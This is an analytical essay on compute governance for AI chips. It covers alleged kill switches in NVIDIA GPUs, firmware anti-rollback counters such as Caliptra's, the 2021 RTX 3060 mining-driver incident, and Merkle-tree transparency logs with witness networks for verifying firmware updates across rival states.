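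Ten days earlier, on July 21, China's Ministry of State Security had warned that foreign chips and software might contain deliberate backdoors, and suggested using domestic products in the most sensitive positions. It also recommended regular operating system updates, which help protect against ordinary hackers but not against a hostile supplier.

Yuyuantiantan's article of August 10 went into more technical detail. It described three ways to shut down an H20:

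- a circuit in the power management module that cuts the power or makes the voltage unstable;
- altered boot firmware that checks the chip's location or authorization before letting it start;
- an instruction delivered with an update to NVIDIA's driver or to CUDA, the software that developers use to program its GPUs.

The second and third methods are technically plausible, given what a signed update can do. But the article described what someone could build and did not report finding any of it in an H20. It relied partly on the 2024 CNAS report, which noted that leading AI chips already have many of the features that governance functions require. One of these features, secure boot, would help protect a kill switch from the owner, but a chip can have secure boot without having a kill switch.

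The article also argued that the H20 was too slow and used too much energy, and concluded that consumers could choose not to buy it. China has commercial reasons to prefer its own chips, so it is hard to know how much the security argument mattered by itself.

Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reports that Chinese authorities sent notices to a range of companies advising against buying the H20, with the strongest warnings about government and national security work. The CAC does not appear to have published any technical findings. The trade dispute then moved to a more powerful chip, the H200. In January 2026 the US Commerce Department began considering H200 exports to China case by case. By February 24 NVIDIA had sold none there, according to an official's statement to Congress reported in Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold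 Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). Security fears may have contributed, as may US conditions on sales and China's support for its own chip makers.

Even a thorough inspection would not have settled the question for long. If Chinese engineers had examined an H20 in August 2025 and found nothing, their result would have applied only to its circuits and the firmware installed that day, and NVIDIA could have signed a different version in September.

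### NVIDIA's reply and the Clipper Chip

NVIDIA's chief security officer, David Reber, gave a fuller answer on August 5, 2025, in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which also responded to American proposals. According to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Slams Backdoor In Scathing Dismissal Of AI Chip Kill Switches*, Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, had led a bill that would require exported chips to report their location and block unauthorized users from starting them.

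Reber argued that built-in controls create a single point of failure that hackers and hostile states could exploit, and that they would damage trust in American technology. The main historical example was the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip for telephones that the US government introduced in 1993. The NSA had developed it so that investigators could listen to encrypted calls. Two government agencies each held half of every chip's key, and investigators with legal authority could combine the halves.

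In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that users could keep the chip's strong encryption while preventing investigators from reading their calls. With each call, the chip sent a block of data that investigators needed to recover the encryption key. The receiving chip used only a 16-bit checksum to decide whether the block was genuine. A user could try random blocks until one passed, which would take about 65,000 attempts, or around 42 minutes on Blaze's equipment. The call would then go through, but investigators could not recover the key from the fake block.

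Blaze's discovery therefore helped users escape government access and did not give hackers a way in, so it is weak evidence for NVIDIA's claim that criminals would take over a built-in control. Clipper supports the point about trust much better. Few people wanted to buy a product that let the government listen in, even though this function was public and the keys were split between two agencies. Both agencies belonged to the same government, so the split would have done little to reassure a foreign buyer.

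CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) also treats Clipper as a bad example, and it gives Apple's Secure Enclave as a good one. The Secure Enclave is a security component that makes sure a device runs only legitimate firmware and operating systems. But Apple decides what counts as legitimate, and the FBI wanted to use that power in 2016. CNAS also discusses a mechanism that limits communication between chips, with a limit that the exporter could change after the sale. The exporter could adjust it to keep up with new methods of training AI, but could also tighten it for political reasons.

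### Do objections to hard-coded controls apply to firmware?

NVIDIA objects specifically to controls that are wired into a chip. It calls a hardwired kill switch "a permanent flaw beyond user control" and compares it to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. It contrasts this with optional software that customers use with their knowledge and consent.

The objection about permanence mostly doesn't apply if the control is in firmware, because the maker can use an update to repair a faulty halt function, or to remove the function if the law changes.

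The argument about a single point of failure applies to firmware at least as strongly. Someone who takes control of a hardwired switch can use only its one function, but the holder of a firmware signing key can add functions that the designers never planned. Being updatable makes firmware easier to repair than a circuit, but it also gives an attacker more options. A chip that has no kill switch today could receive one in a later update, just as the dealer in NVIDIA's comparison could fit a remote control at the car's next service.

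NVIDIA's current products already have this problem. The company can truthfully say that its chips contain no kill switch, but a foreign buyer can still worry that the next update will add one.

NVIDIA's emphasis on consent has also become harder to maintain. In December 2025 it described its fleet monitoring software as optional. On November 30, 2026, it announced that cloud providers outside the United States must use the software if they rent out its data-center GPUs, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers*. 박 (2026) reports in *엔비디아, 中 AI칩 우회로 차단…"위치 확인 의무화"* that the software, called Fleet Intelligence, was already running on more than 100,000 GPUs. The announcement was part of an effort to stop Chinese companies from getting around export controls.

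Fleet Intelligence is not a kill switch, and the part that customers install is open-source software on the server. But NVIDIA made an optional check compulsory in less than a year without changing the hardware. A buyer who had accepted the software because it was optional would have been relying on a company policy that NVIDIA could change.

### What a mandate adds to the maker's existing power

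Supporters of governance functions can point out that the maker can already sign any firmware for its chips. If the US government wanted to disable foreign chips, it could try to force NVIDIA to write firmware that does so today. On this view, a law that requires a location check or an operating license creates no new danger.

A mandate would make the maker's existing signing power easier to abuse. Apple was able to tell the court that the FBI's software did not exist and that its engineers would need weeks to write it. If the law already required a halt function in every chip, the maker would have written and tested one. A government might then need only a new list of chip identities or a different number in a settings file. The company would have less reason to object, and fewer employees would need to know.

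A mandate could also weaken the owner's defenses. An owner can currently decline an update or keep a sensitive cluster off the network. A compulsory location check requires a connection over which the chip can send data. If the chip also needs regular renewals to keep working, its owner cannot simply keep firmware that seems safe. CNAS considers it an advantage that licensing would require users to keep updating their chips, because the maker could then fix security flaws. The same requirement would help a government deliver hostile firmware.

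Owners would also find the hardware harder to alter. A government that wants to stop smugglers from removing a license check has to protect the check against whoever has the chip. The same protections would stop an honest owner from removing a hostile function.

A carefully written mandate could reduce the danger by imposing limits that do not exist today, for example by requiring the maker to log every update publicly. But if the law requires only the governance function, a foreign buyer is worse off than with today's chips.

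### Can an owner refuse?

Aarne and Petrie offer another reply, for agreements in which chips verify what their users are doing but do not enforce any rules. In their design, users verify deliberately, so they can always know what they are verifying and can refuse a demand that is illegal, for example. They conclude that such a scheme would not significantly increase a government's ability to abuse its power. Computers already make surveillance fairly easy for a determined state.

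This description is reasonable for a chip that runs the promised firmware. If someone replaces that firmware, the user can no longer rely on what the chip displays. A hostile version could request the chip's location and, once the user agrees, send a stolen encryption key along with it. It could also appear to accept a refusal and send the data anyway.

Remote attestation does not solve the problem as long as the maker supplies the reference values. The owner could see that the hash had changed, but an honest update changes the hash too. To tell the difference, the owner would have to examine the new source code and confirm that it compiles to the signed file.

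An owner can still enforce a refusal by physically disconnecting the chip from the network, which stops it from sending a report whatever the firmware does. Disconnecting it does not stop a timer, however, and an update could add one to a scheme that was only meant to verify.

Aarne and Petrie recognize that rival states may not trust each other's designs, and warn that a deliberate flaw in one bloc's licensing mechanism could let that bloc restrict another's chips in unexpected ways. They suggest, among other options, putting two security processors in each device, each designed and made by a different bloc, and having the device lock itself if their outputs don't match. This would make secret surveillance much harder, because one bloc's processor could not send out a message without a matching output from the other. But either bloc could disable the device by making its own processor give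 a different output.

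## How does a chip refuse older firmware, and what does that cost its owner?

Old firmware keeps its valid signature, so secure boot alone would let an owner remove a location check by reinstalling an earlier version. Anti-rollback protection prevents this by having the chip refuse any firmware older than the version recorded in a counter that can only go up. This can also stop an honest owner from going back to an earlier version when the newest firmware is faulty or hostile.

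### How the counter works

The maker puts a security version number in a firmware image before signing it. This number is separate from the version number that customers see, and the maker normally raises it only when a release should permanently replace earlier ones. The chip stores the lowest security version number it will accept.

Caliptra, an open-source root of trust for data-center chips, has unusually detailed public documentation. Aarne and Petrie name it as a possible basis for a design that rival states could trust. CHIPS Alliance's *Security Version Number (SVN) Anti-Rollback Specification* describes its version check, which in simplified form has four steps:

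1. At start-up, code in the chip's read-only memory checks the firmware's signature. The signature covers the version number, so the owner cannot edit the number.
2. The chip reads the stored minimum from its fuses.
3. It compares the two numbers and rejects the firmware if its number is below the minimum.
4. If the signed firmware calls for a higher minimum, the read-only code burns more fuses before any replaceable firmware starts.

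Only the read-only code can burn the fuses that set the minimum firmware version, so an attacker who finds a bug in the running firmware cannot use it to raise that minimum.

A fuse can change from 0 to 1 but never back, so a chip can't store its minimum firmware version as an ordinary binary number. Going from 3 to 4 would mean changing 011 to 100, which requires resetting two fuses. The chip instead counts burned fuses, so 11100000 means 3 and 11110000 means 4. Engineers call this a thermometer code, and Microchip documents one with 256 fuses. Caliptra's recommended layout has three fuses for each step and counts the step if any of them reads 1, because a fuse is much more likely to stick at 0 than to change to 1 by itself.

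Designers also have to decide when the minimum version rises. *Firmware Rollback Protections*, guidance from the American research nonprofit MITRE, describes two common arrangements. The chip can raise the minimum automatically once the new firmware has started successfully, or it can wait for a secure message from an authorized management service confirming that the new version works. Raising it automatically prevents an attacker from reinstalling the old version, but it also prevents the owner from doing so if the new one has a fault. Waiting gives the owner time to test, but an attacker can still exploit the old version's flaws until the message arrives.

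### An example with three versions

Suppose version 3 of a chip's firmware has no location check. Version 4 adds one, but a flaw lets the owner skip it, and version 5 repairs the flaw. The stored minimum determines which of them the chip will run:

| Stored minimum | Version 3 (no check) | Version 4 (flawed check) | Version 5 (repaired check) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| 4 | Blocked | Runs | Runs |
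| 5 | Blocked | Blocked | Runs |

After version 5 is published, the owner of a chip whose minimum is still 3 or 4 can ignore it and install version 4, even if the chip never had version 4 before. Petrie points out that every signed release above the stored minimum stays usable, so owners could exploit a single bad release indefinitely on chips they last updated before it came out. Petrie therefore wants makers to test each version thoroughly and to follow any flawed release with a fixed one that raises the minimum.

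That advice works for owners who want the repair. Rohlf (2024), writing about chips that enforce export controls, objects that patching is harder when an adversary has the hardware. A flaw shared by every chip of one model would also make the attack very cheap. Petrie proposes pressuring owners from outside the chip. A government could require the update by law or as a condition of future purchases, and the maker could make it a condition of the warranty. None of these measures would affect a smuggler, who has no warranty.

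An expiry date would close part of the gap. *A Modular End-to-End Framework for Secure Firmware Updates on Embedded Systems* (Falas, Konstantinou and Michael, 2020) gives each update package a "best-before" time, after which a device refuses to install it. Once version 4 had expired, no chip would install it, even one that had never received version 5. But a chip already running version 4 could keep running it, and the method requires a clock that the owner cannot set back.

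### Why a verifier wants to know the minimum

An attestation report covers only the moment when the chip made it. Suppose a chip's stored minimum is version 3, and the chip reports that it is running version 5. The owner can then restart it with version 3, work without the location check, and return to version 5 before the next report. If the chip reports once a day, the owner could break the rules for most of the day and the chip would still pass every time.

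Once the minimum is 5, the chip can no longer go back to a version before 5. A report of the minimum also stays useful for much longer than a report of the current version, because the counter cannot go down. Unless someone defeats the counter, a chip with a reported minimum of 5 will never run version 3 or 4, but it could still run a version 6 that drops the location check.

Petrie recommends that owners raise the minimum firmware version when they first install licensing firmware, then prove by attestation that they have done so. If the chip's attestation report doesn't include the minimum, an update could add it to the report. If the chip raises the minimum automatically, a verifier could also infer it from the running version, since a chip that has started version 5 must have a minimum of at least 5. If the chip delays the change, the verifier needs both the running version and the minimum.

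A chip can have the counter without being able to prove it. During a supply shortage, NVIDIA offered six Ampere products, including one form of the A100, without an external security chip called the CEC. According to NVIDIA's *Introduction of Alternate Ampere PCIe Products Without CEC*, these boards kept secure boot and rollback protection but lost firmware attestation and the ability to revoke keys. A regulator could order the boards' owners to raise the minimum firmware version, but would have to inspect the boards or trust the owners to have done it.

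### The driver that lifted NVIDIA's mining limit

In 2021, a single genuine release from NVIDIA mistakenly enabled full Ethereum mining on its GeForce RTX 3060 graphics card. NVIDIA had designed the card to slow down when mining that cryptocurrency, so that miners would leave the cards for gamers. According to Legit Reviews' *Mistake Enables Full GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining*, the limit depended on a secure handshake between the driver, the chip and the card's start-up firmware.

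In March, NVIDIA released driver 470.05 to developers and people testing early versions of Windows. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* reports that two German technology sites soon found RTX 3060 cards mining at full speed. Notebookcheck reported that the rate rose from 25 million hashes per second to between 45 and 50 million. NVIDIA's Bryan Del Rizzo told TechRadar that the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development" (*Did Nvidia just unlock RTX 3060 cryptomining by mistake?*).

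The handshake had worked, because the driver really did come from NVIDIA. NVIDIA withdrew the driver, but people could still download copies elsewhere. NVIDIA then set a minimum version, as Petrie recommends for firmware. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle* reports that cards shipped from mid-May would require driver 466.27 or newer and would not work with the faulty one. The requirement applied only to new cards, so miners who already owned a card could keep using the faulty driver.

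This case also shows why a chip needs a separate security version number. Driver 466.27 was newer than 470.05, despite its lower number, because NVIDIA was developing several series of drivers at once. A chip that compared only the public version numbers would have accepted the faulty driver and rejected the repaired one.

This mining limit was in a driver, but the same mistake could happen in firmware. It would be worse under an arms-control treaty, because rival governments would have to decide whether the maker had made the release by accident.

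### What NVIDIA documents about its AI chips

NVIDIA publishes little about how its AI chips store a minimum firmware version. Petrie thinks the H100 could support licensing, mainly because a product brief for the H100 NVL, a version of the H100, lists rollback protection among the functions of the board's CEC chip. Petrie reasons that rollback protection needs secure memory to store the minimum version.

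The inference that some protected memory exists is sound, but the brief attributes the protection to the CEC, an external chip, so any spare memory might be there rather than in the GPU. The brief also refers only to firmware that the GPU starts from its own ROM, whereas the driver loads other GPU firmware from files on the server. A governance function in those files would need a version check too, which the brief doesn't mention.

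Later documents describe the protection's purpose more clearly than its mechanism. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) includes software rollback among the attacks that the chips' confidential computing mode should withstand. Confidential computing encrypts a customer's work so that the cloud operator cannot read it. The paper excludes sophisticated physical attacks.

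NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* warns users of this mode that returning to firmware 1.7.1 or earlier is "not supported" on some Hopper systems after installing 1.8.0 or later. This could mean that a counter blocks the return or only that NVIDIA has not tested it.

A failed downgrade doesn't prove that a counter exists, either. According to NVIDIA's *Known Issues* for its DGX B200 servers, an owner who has installed firmware bundle 26.07.1 cannot reinstall an earlier bundle's firmware for the retimer, a component that cleans up electrical signals between chips. NVIDIA calls this a design limitation, and it occurs even though the retimer's version is the same in both bundles. A regulator relying on rollback protection would need the maker to state which components have a counter, where it is, and what raises it.

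### What the owner gives up

Suppose version 5 contains a hidden timer as well as the repaired location check. The owner installs it, which raises the minimum version to 5, and a month later the chips begin to stop working. Anti-rollback protection prevents the owner from returning to version 4, so they can leave the chips off, keep using version 5 despite the timer, or wait for version 6 from the same company that signed version 5.

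A release can also raise the minimum by mistake. CHIPS Alliance warns that nobody can undo the increase, and that recovery requires another release with a number at least as high as the new minimum. Anyone who buys a used Caliptra chip inherits the previous owner's minimum.

The counter could serve as an off switch. If someone raised the minimum to 6 while the newest firmware was version 5, the chip would have no firmware it was allowed to run. MITRE warns that an attacker who can forge increases could disable a device this way. Caliptra partly guards against this. Its component manifest, a signed list of firmware components and their minimum versions, cannot set a component's minimum above that component's current version, so the firmware that raises the minimum can still run afterwards. This doesn't help if that firmware is malicious.

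NIST's guidance reflects the conflict between blocking old firmware and being able to recover. The agency's early guidelines for BIOS, the firmware that starts a computer, recommend rollback protection but don't require it, according to a question-and-answer article (Firmware Security's *NIST SP 800-193*). *BIOS Protection Guidelines* also allows an authorized return to an earlier version during recovery.

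*Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2017), a draft that NIST finalized in 2018, extended the agency's advice to other devices, including graphics processors. It calls for protecting firmware, detecting corruption and recovering from it. OpenPRoT's *Firmware Resiliency*, part of an open specification for roots of trust, builds on the same three principles. Neither document was designed for an owner who distrusts the signer. If the signed firmware is malicious, detection finds nothing wrong, and recovery may restore the malicious version.

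### Ways to give the owner a way back

Four design changes could reduce the burden on owners. Engineers have documented each one, at least in part, for ordinary security, but the idea that they could be used to settle disputes between a government and a foreign owner is an inference.

| Change | Status | Can it undo an honest mistake? | Can it undo a hostile update? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay raising the minimum | Documented | Yes, if the fault appears in time | Only if the owner notices in time |
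| Require the owner's consent | Documented as a user command; use in governance inferred | Yes, until the owner consents | Only if the owner notices before consenting |
| Re-release the old behavior | Documented | Yes | Only if the maker cooperates |
| Separate security from policy | Separate counters documented; this division inferred | Yes, in the policy part | Only in the policy part |

**A delayed minimum** lets owners try new firmware before the chip starts refusing the older version. Caliptra's specification allows this delay only for separate components and the list that describes them. For example, a component could be at version 10 with a minimum of 7, and the owner could still return to versions 7 to 9. For Caliptra's own firmware and its main manifest, the chip raises the minimum to match the new version as soon as it has authenticated that version.

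A delay has the same limits as any other trial of an update. A month of continuous work would expose Yuyuantiantan's 500-hour timer, but not necessarily one set for a particular date. If the change depends on a message, whoever controls the network can block it. In some designs MITRE describes, a device that doesn't receive the message never accepts the new firmware and doesn't start working. If the device keeps running without the message, the owner could block the message to keep the option of going back to the older firmware.

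**Owner consent** can be given through an existing command. oneAPI's *Firmware Security Version*, part of a programming interface for accelerators, lets a user read the security version from a device's fuses and set it to that of the installed firmware. An owner could test an update for as long as they liked before making it permanent. This arrangement suits owners who want others to trust them, since a smuggler would never consent. The regulator could ask for a report of the minimum version and treat a low number as a refusal, but it would then need a way to respond to owners who gain by waiting.

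**Re-releasing the old behavior** gets around the counter without lowering it. The maker takes the code of version 3, labels it version 6 and signs it again. MITRE notes that vendors can do this even when users cannot go back, and it is probably the quickest way to repair an honest mistake on thousands of chips. But it leaves a foreign owner dependent on the maker. It should also worry the verifier, because the counter restricts only the owner, not what the maker signs. If version 6 is really version 3, it has no location check, and every chip will accept it.

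**Separate counters** for firmware and policy would let an owner keep a security repair without keeping a new restriction. Suppose version 5 of the firmware fixes a memory bug, while version 3 of a policy file tightens a limit on training. If both share one counter, accepting the bug fix makes the tighter limit permanent. Separate counters would let the responsible parties allow a return to policy 2 while still blocking firmware 4. A treaty partner would probably insist that the owner could not make that choice alone.

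Caliptra has some of the parts this would need. Its component manifest can list up to 127 components, each with its own version and minimum version. The manifest also has a version number, and once its minimum has risen, the chip rejects older manifests, which might contain weaker rules. However, the specification separates components, such as different pieces of firmware, and does not distinguish security repairs from policy.

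Current AI servers may not allow the separation. On the DGX B200, NVIDIA requires owners to update the whole GPU tray at once, not the GPU firmware by itself. The signer could also hide a new restriction in the part labeled as security, since that code has to read and apply the policy file. Separate counters therefore help only if someone independent examines the security updates.

### How the protection fails

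Anti-rollback protection depends on the signature check. In February 2025, researchers at Google and AMD disclosed that many AMD processors used an unsuitable hash function to check microcode, the updatable low-level instructions inside a processor. Someone with administrator access to a machine could create altered microcode that the processor would accept as genuine. A version counter offers little protection against this flaw, because an attacker who can forge a valid image can also choose its version number. The affected chips were general-purpose processors, but an AI accelerator with the same flaw would lose both its signature protection and its rollback protection.

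Sometimes the fault is in the stored number itself. GCVE's *Security Version Number Mutable to Older Versions*, a page in a public catalog of security flaws, lists nine vulnerabilities of this type. The most recent, from April 2025, affects the BIOS in some Dell computers. An attacker who already had extensive access to the machine could use it to block BIOS upgrades, whereas designers usually worry about downgrades. MITRE's *Firmware Update Rollbacks Allowed* cites another case, in which researchers found that attackers could bypass the anti-rollback mechanism in a Diebold Nixdorf device and install firmware with known flaws.

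Physical attacks can defeat the check even if the code has no mistakes. An attacker might try to disrupt the version comparison, as well as the signature check, with the voltage disturbance that Petrie and Aarne describe. Caliptra also has a fuse that turns off anti-rollback protection. It is meant for development and manufacturing, and CHIPS Alliance warns that the factory must never set it on a chip for sale. A buyer or regulator would therefore want proof that the fuse has not been set.

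Even a counter that works perfectly eventually runs out of fuses. CHIPS Alliance gives Caliptra 128 bits for its own firmware's security version, enough for monthly increases for more than ten years. But in one example configuration, each component's minimum has only eight steps. Quarterly increases would use them up in two years, well before an AI chip stops being useful. After that, a Caliptra chip still enforces its highest minimum, but if the next release has a flaw, no later update can use that counter to block it.

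CHIPS Alliance expects this to be rare, because makers can release new versions without raising the minimum version each time. A mandate could make it more common if regulators wanted every new rule to be irreversible. Petrie's licensing design would also use spare fuses to record spent licenses. With such a chip, a regulator might have to raise the minimum only for serious security flaws and find another way to keep owners from returning to old policies.

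## Can every affected state see every update?

A version counter limits what an owner can install, but the maker can still sign hostile firmware and send it only to one country's chips. A transparency log makes that harder to hide. It is a public record of every update, and its operator cannot change or delete old entries without leaving evidence.

NVIDIA already publishes something similar through its reference-value service, from which verifiers download the hashes of acceptable firmware. But each customer queries the service separately and cannot easily tell whether other customers get the same answers. A foreign government would want to know that its chips received the same firmware as other countries' chips, and that it sees the same record as other countries.

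### How a log proves what it contains

A log entry for a firmware update might contain the chip model, the version number and the hash of the image. Logs store these entries in a Merkle tree, which the cryptographer Ralph Merkle invented in the 1970s. The tree lets a chip check one update without downloading every entry, as it would have to if the operator signed a list of them.

In a log with four entries, A, B, C and D, the operator hashes each entry to get a, b, c and d. It joins a and b and hashes the result to get ab, then does the same with c and d to get cd. It then hashes ab and cd together to get a hash called the root. Changing one character of A would change a, ab and the root. The operator signs the root along with the number of entries, and the result is called a signed tree head, or checkpoint.

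Suppose a chip receives update C and must check that the update is in the log. The operator supplies the signed tree head and an inclusion proof, which here consists of two hashes, d and ab. The chip hashes C itself, combines that hash with d to get cd, combines ab with cd, and compares the result with the signed root. If C were not in the log, nobody could find hashes that led to the right root.

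Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to the proof. A log with 2^20 entries, just over a million, needs 20 hashes. At 32 bytes each, the proof takes up

20 × 32 = 640 bytes.

The hashes of all the entries would take up about 34 megabytes. A chip maker that released 1,000 images a year would need more than a thousand years to fill a log of this size.

A consistency proof shows that the operator has not altered earlier entries. Suppose the log grows from four entries to eight. Someone who kept the old root needs only one more hash, which covers the four new entries. Combining the two should give the new root. If the operator had secretly changed one of the first four entries, the result would not match. Other log sizes can require a few more hashes, but the method is the same.

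### Two versions of the same log

Inclusion and consistency proofs don't stop an operator from keeping two trees and showing them to different people, which is called a split-view attack. The operator could show the general public a tree with a harmless version 6, and show only the data centers in one country a tree with a hostile version 6 in the same place. Both trees would pass every check as long as each viewer only received proofs from one of them.

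The victims could expose it by comparing tree heads with someone outside the country. Two signed heads with the same number of entries but different roots prove that the operator cheated. But an attacker who controls the victims' network could block the comparison.

Witnesses make the comparison in advance. A witness is an independent party that remembers the last tree head it signed. Under the *tlog witness* specification, it receives each new head with a consistency proof, and an honest witness returns a signature only if the new head is consistent with the last one it signed. The chip accepts a head only if enough witnesses have signed it.

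Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* recommends choosing a fixed pool of witnesses and requiring signatures from a set number of them. Suppose there are 15 witnesses and the chip requires eight signatures. To get two conflicting heads accepted, the operator needs two groups of eight. These groups must share at least one witness, and an honest witness will not sign both heads, so the operator needs at least one dishonest witness. If the chip requires ten signatures, the groups share at least five witnesses, so the operator needs at least five dishonest ones. In general, with n witnesses and q required signatures, the groups share at least 2q − n witnesses.

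If the chip requires only three signatures out of 15, the operator can show one tree to three witnesses and the other tree to three others, and none of them has to be dishonest. Requiring more signatures prevents this but makes updates easier to block. If ten of the 15 must sign, six absent witnesses are enough to stop every update.

For rival states, the witnesses' nationality may matter more than their number. *Witnessing Sigstore's transparency log from the Ethereum blockchain* raises the problem that a government could order several organizations in its territory to comply. A rule requiring signatures from ten of 15 witnesses would not reassure a Chinese buyer if ten of the witnesses were American companies. Syta and colleagues allow for rules based on groups of witnesses, so a chip could require signatures from every bloc. No chip would then accept an update unless each bloc's witness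 had seen a tree head that included it. The signature would confirm only that the witness had seen a consistent log, not that its government approved of the update.

A public blockchain could replace the witnesses. In *Decentralized Firmware Integrity Verification for Cyber-Physical Systems Using Ethereum Blockchain*, Hossain and Altarawneh (2026) registered the hash of one Arduino firmware image on a test network. Registration took about 15 seconds and would cost around 12 cents. But their checking program has to connect to the blockchain, and many sensitive data centers would not allow that.

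### Two early experiments

When Syta and colleagues presented their witness protocol, CoSi, in 2016, it was not clear whether large numbers of witnesses could sign quickly enough. CoSi arranges the witnesses in a tree. The log operator sends a statement down the tree, and each witness adds its part of the signature on the way back up. This produces one combined signature of about 100 bytes, which a device can check almost as fast as an ordinary one. If some witnesses are offline, the signature records which ones are missing.

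In tests, 8,192 witnesses signed a statement in slightly over two seconds on average, with a simulated round-trip delay of 200 milliseconds between them. Collecting separate signatures instead became impractical beyond about 256 witnesses. All the witnesses ran on at most 32 physical machines, so the experiment did not test how hard it would be to recruit thousands of independent organizations. AI chips would probably not need so many witnesses. Ten separate signatures of 64 bytes each take up 640 bytes, the same as the inclusion proof.

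Hof and Carle (2017), in *Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability*, tested a log by replaying 3,010 releases, dated April 2015 to June 2017, from the update history of Debian, a widely used version of Linux. The log grew to about 270,000 entries. Its tree took up only 443 megabytes, while the source code, which the log also stored, took up 396 gigabytes. A computer checking a release received about 2.9 kilobytes for the inclusion proof and 2.6 kilobytes for the consistency proof, including network overhead.

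The log worked well, but Debian's releases were less tidy than the log's design assumed. At any time, several hundred compiled packages had no matching source code. In 1,293 of the releases, at least one package had changed without getting a new version number. Hof and Carle treat these as irregularities in the release process and don't report an attack. But a real attack would have been hard to spot among so many false alarms. A chip maker would need much stricter release practices before a rival government could treat a missing source file as evidence of sabotage.

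Hof and Carle also describe an attack that works even if everyone sees the same log. The attacker logs a hostile version 1.2.1, offers it only to the victim, and immediately releases a clean version 1.3.0 to everybody else. Both versions are in the log, but hardly anyone installs the hostile one, so few people look at it. Hof and Carle suggest publishing updates on a fixed schedule, or raising an alarm when two updates come close together. For AI chips, the alarm would also flag genuine emergency repairs, and somebody would have to investigate each one.

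Two independent operators can guard against split views if each records the other's tree heads in its own log and people who watch both logs look for contradictions. The scheme fails if the operators work together. It would suit rival states unusually well, because the United States and China could each run a log, and neither would have much reason to help the other hide an update.

### Logs in use today

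Google runs a log for the system software on its Pixel phones. According to Google's *Pixel Binary Transparency*, the log covers the Pixel 6 and newer models, and each entry identifies a release and gives a hash that represents its software. To check a phone, the owner connects it to a computer and runs a program that looks for the phone's entry and prints "OK" or "FAILURE". Google's *Pixel Binary Transparency Technical Details Page* describes the consistency check as optional for owners because third parties run it continually.

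In May 2026 Google added its own Android apps and some separately updated parts of the operating system to its log of released software. Google's *Evolving Verifiable Trust* describes a signature as a certificate of origin and a log entry as a certificate of intent. If a thief signs malware with Google's key, or an internal test build gets out, the file has a valid signature but no log entry. However, a log would probably not have caught the driver that lifted NVIDIA's mining limit, because NVIDIA released it on purpose, without noticing that it lifted the limit.

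Apple's Private Cloud Compute is closer to what an AI treaty would need. It handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains that the user's device first requires the server to attest to its software. The device then encrypts the request so that only servers running software from the public log can read it.

Apple originally ran this service on its own chips. In June 2026 it announced an extension to NVIDIA GPUs in Google's data centers, which NVIDIA identifies as Blackwell chips. In *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple includes firmware in its transparency guarantees and promises to publish all the binaries (the compiled files that the machines run). Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of the hardware. For any component that could leak users' data if compromised, attestation relies on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors.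 This resembles Aarne and Petrie's idea of two security processors from different blocs, although the suppliers Apple names (NVIDIA, Intel and Google) are all American. The extension was still in preview in July 2026, according to InfoQ (2026).

Apple's system would not protect a GPU's owner from a kill switch, because the check happens on the user's device. iPhones would not send requests to a server with unlogged firmware, but the server's GPUs would still run that firmware.

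ArmoredWitness, a small open-source device for running a witness, itself rejects unlogged firmware. Its *Transparency* document describes how the developers log every piece of firmware stored outside the device's permanent memory.

| System | Who checks the log | What happens to unlogged software |
|---|---|---|
| Google Pixel | The owner, from a connected computer | The phone can run it, but the check fails |
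| Apple Private Cloud Compute | The user's device, before it sends a request | The server can run it but receives no user data |
| ArmoredWitness | The device itself, at each update and start-up | The device refuses it |

Public witness networks are still small. Transparency.dev reports that trusted custodians hold 15 ArmoredWitness devices and that a single team, Google's TrustFabric, is responsible for the whole network. Transparency.dev would like more independent organizations to take part. IPng Networks, a network operator, already runs public witnesses and has promised to support its testing witness until December 2029. In April 2026, TrustFabric was still preparing its own production witness, according to Transparency.dev. Governments could use the same software and formats, but they would have to appoint witnesses that their rivals accept.

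### Detecting abuse or refusing the update

Outsiders who only watch the log may not discover an attack until after it has worked. The prospect of later discovery can still deter a company that depends on its reputation. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographic engineer, wrote on Transparency.dev in December 2025 that a log lets its operator stake its reputation to give others time to check the entries. He also warned that a log is useless if nobody monitors it. But a government that wanted to shut down a rival's data centers during a crisis might not care if investigators identified it a week later.

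A chip that refuses unlogged firmware forces the attacker to publish evidence first. Before ArmoredWitness installs an update, it makes three checks:

1. It verifies the log's signature on the tree head.
2. It uses the inclusion proof to confirm that the log contains the update's manifest, a short description of the firmware and how the developers built it.
3. It hashes the firmware and compares the result with the hash in the manifest.

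If any check fails, the device rejects the update. It stores the proof next to the firmware and checks it again at start-up. It records the highest version that has started successfully, and halts if it is running an older one.

None of these three checks requires a witness's signature, so the log's operator could in principle sign a separate tree for one device. An AI chip for rival states would also need to check that enough witnesses from different blocs had signed the same tree head. The extra data would not be a burden, because a 640-byte inclusion proof and ten witness signatures total 1,280 bytes, while one ArmoredWitness firmware image is about 17 megabytes.

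The harder problem is where to put the check on chips already in use. Google's *USB Armory* describes a demonstration on a small commercial computer whose read-only memory Google could not change. The developers put the check in the first piece of replaceable firmware instead, and called this an obvious shortcoming. Existing AI accelerators have the same limitation, because their permanent code checks a signature but not a log.

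An update could still add the log check to the firmware that installs later updates. As long as every update went through that firmware, the maker could remove the check only by publishing another update in the log. However, someone with access to the board could write a signed but unlogged image directly into flash memory, and the permanent code would accept it. The check therefore protects an owner better against remote attacks than against a maintenance worker who has the maker's help. New chips could avoid this weakness by putting the log check in read-only memory, along with a way to replace the witnesses' keys.

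### What an offline chip can check

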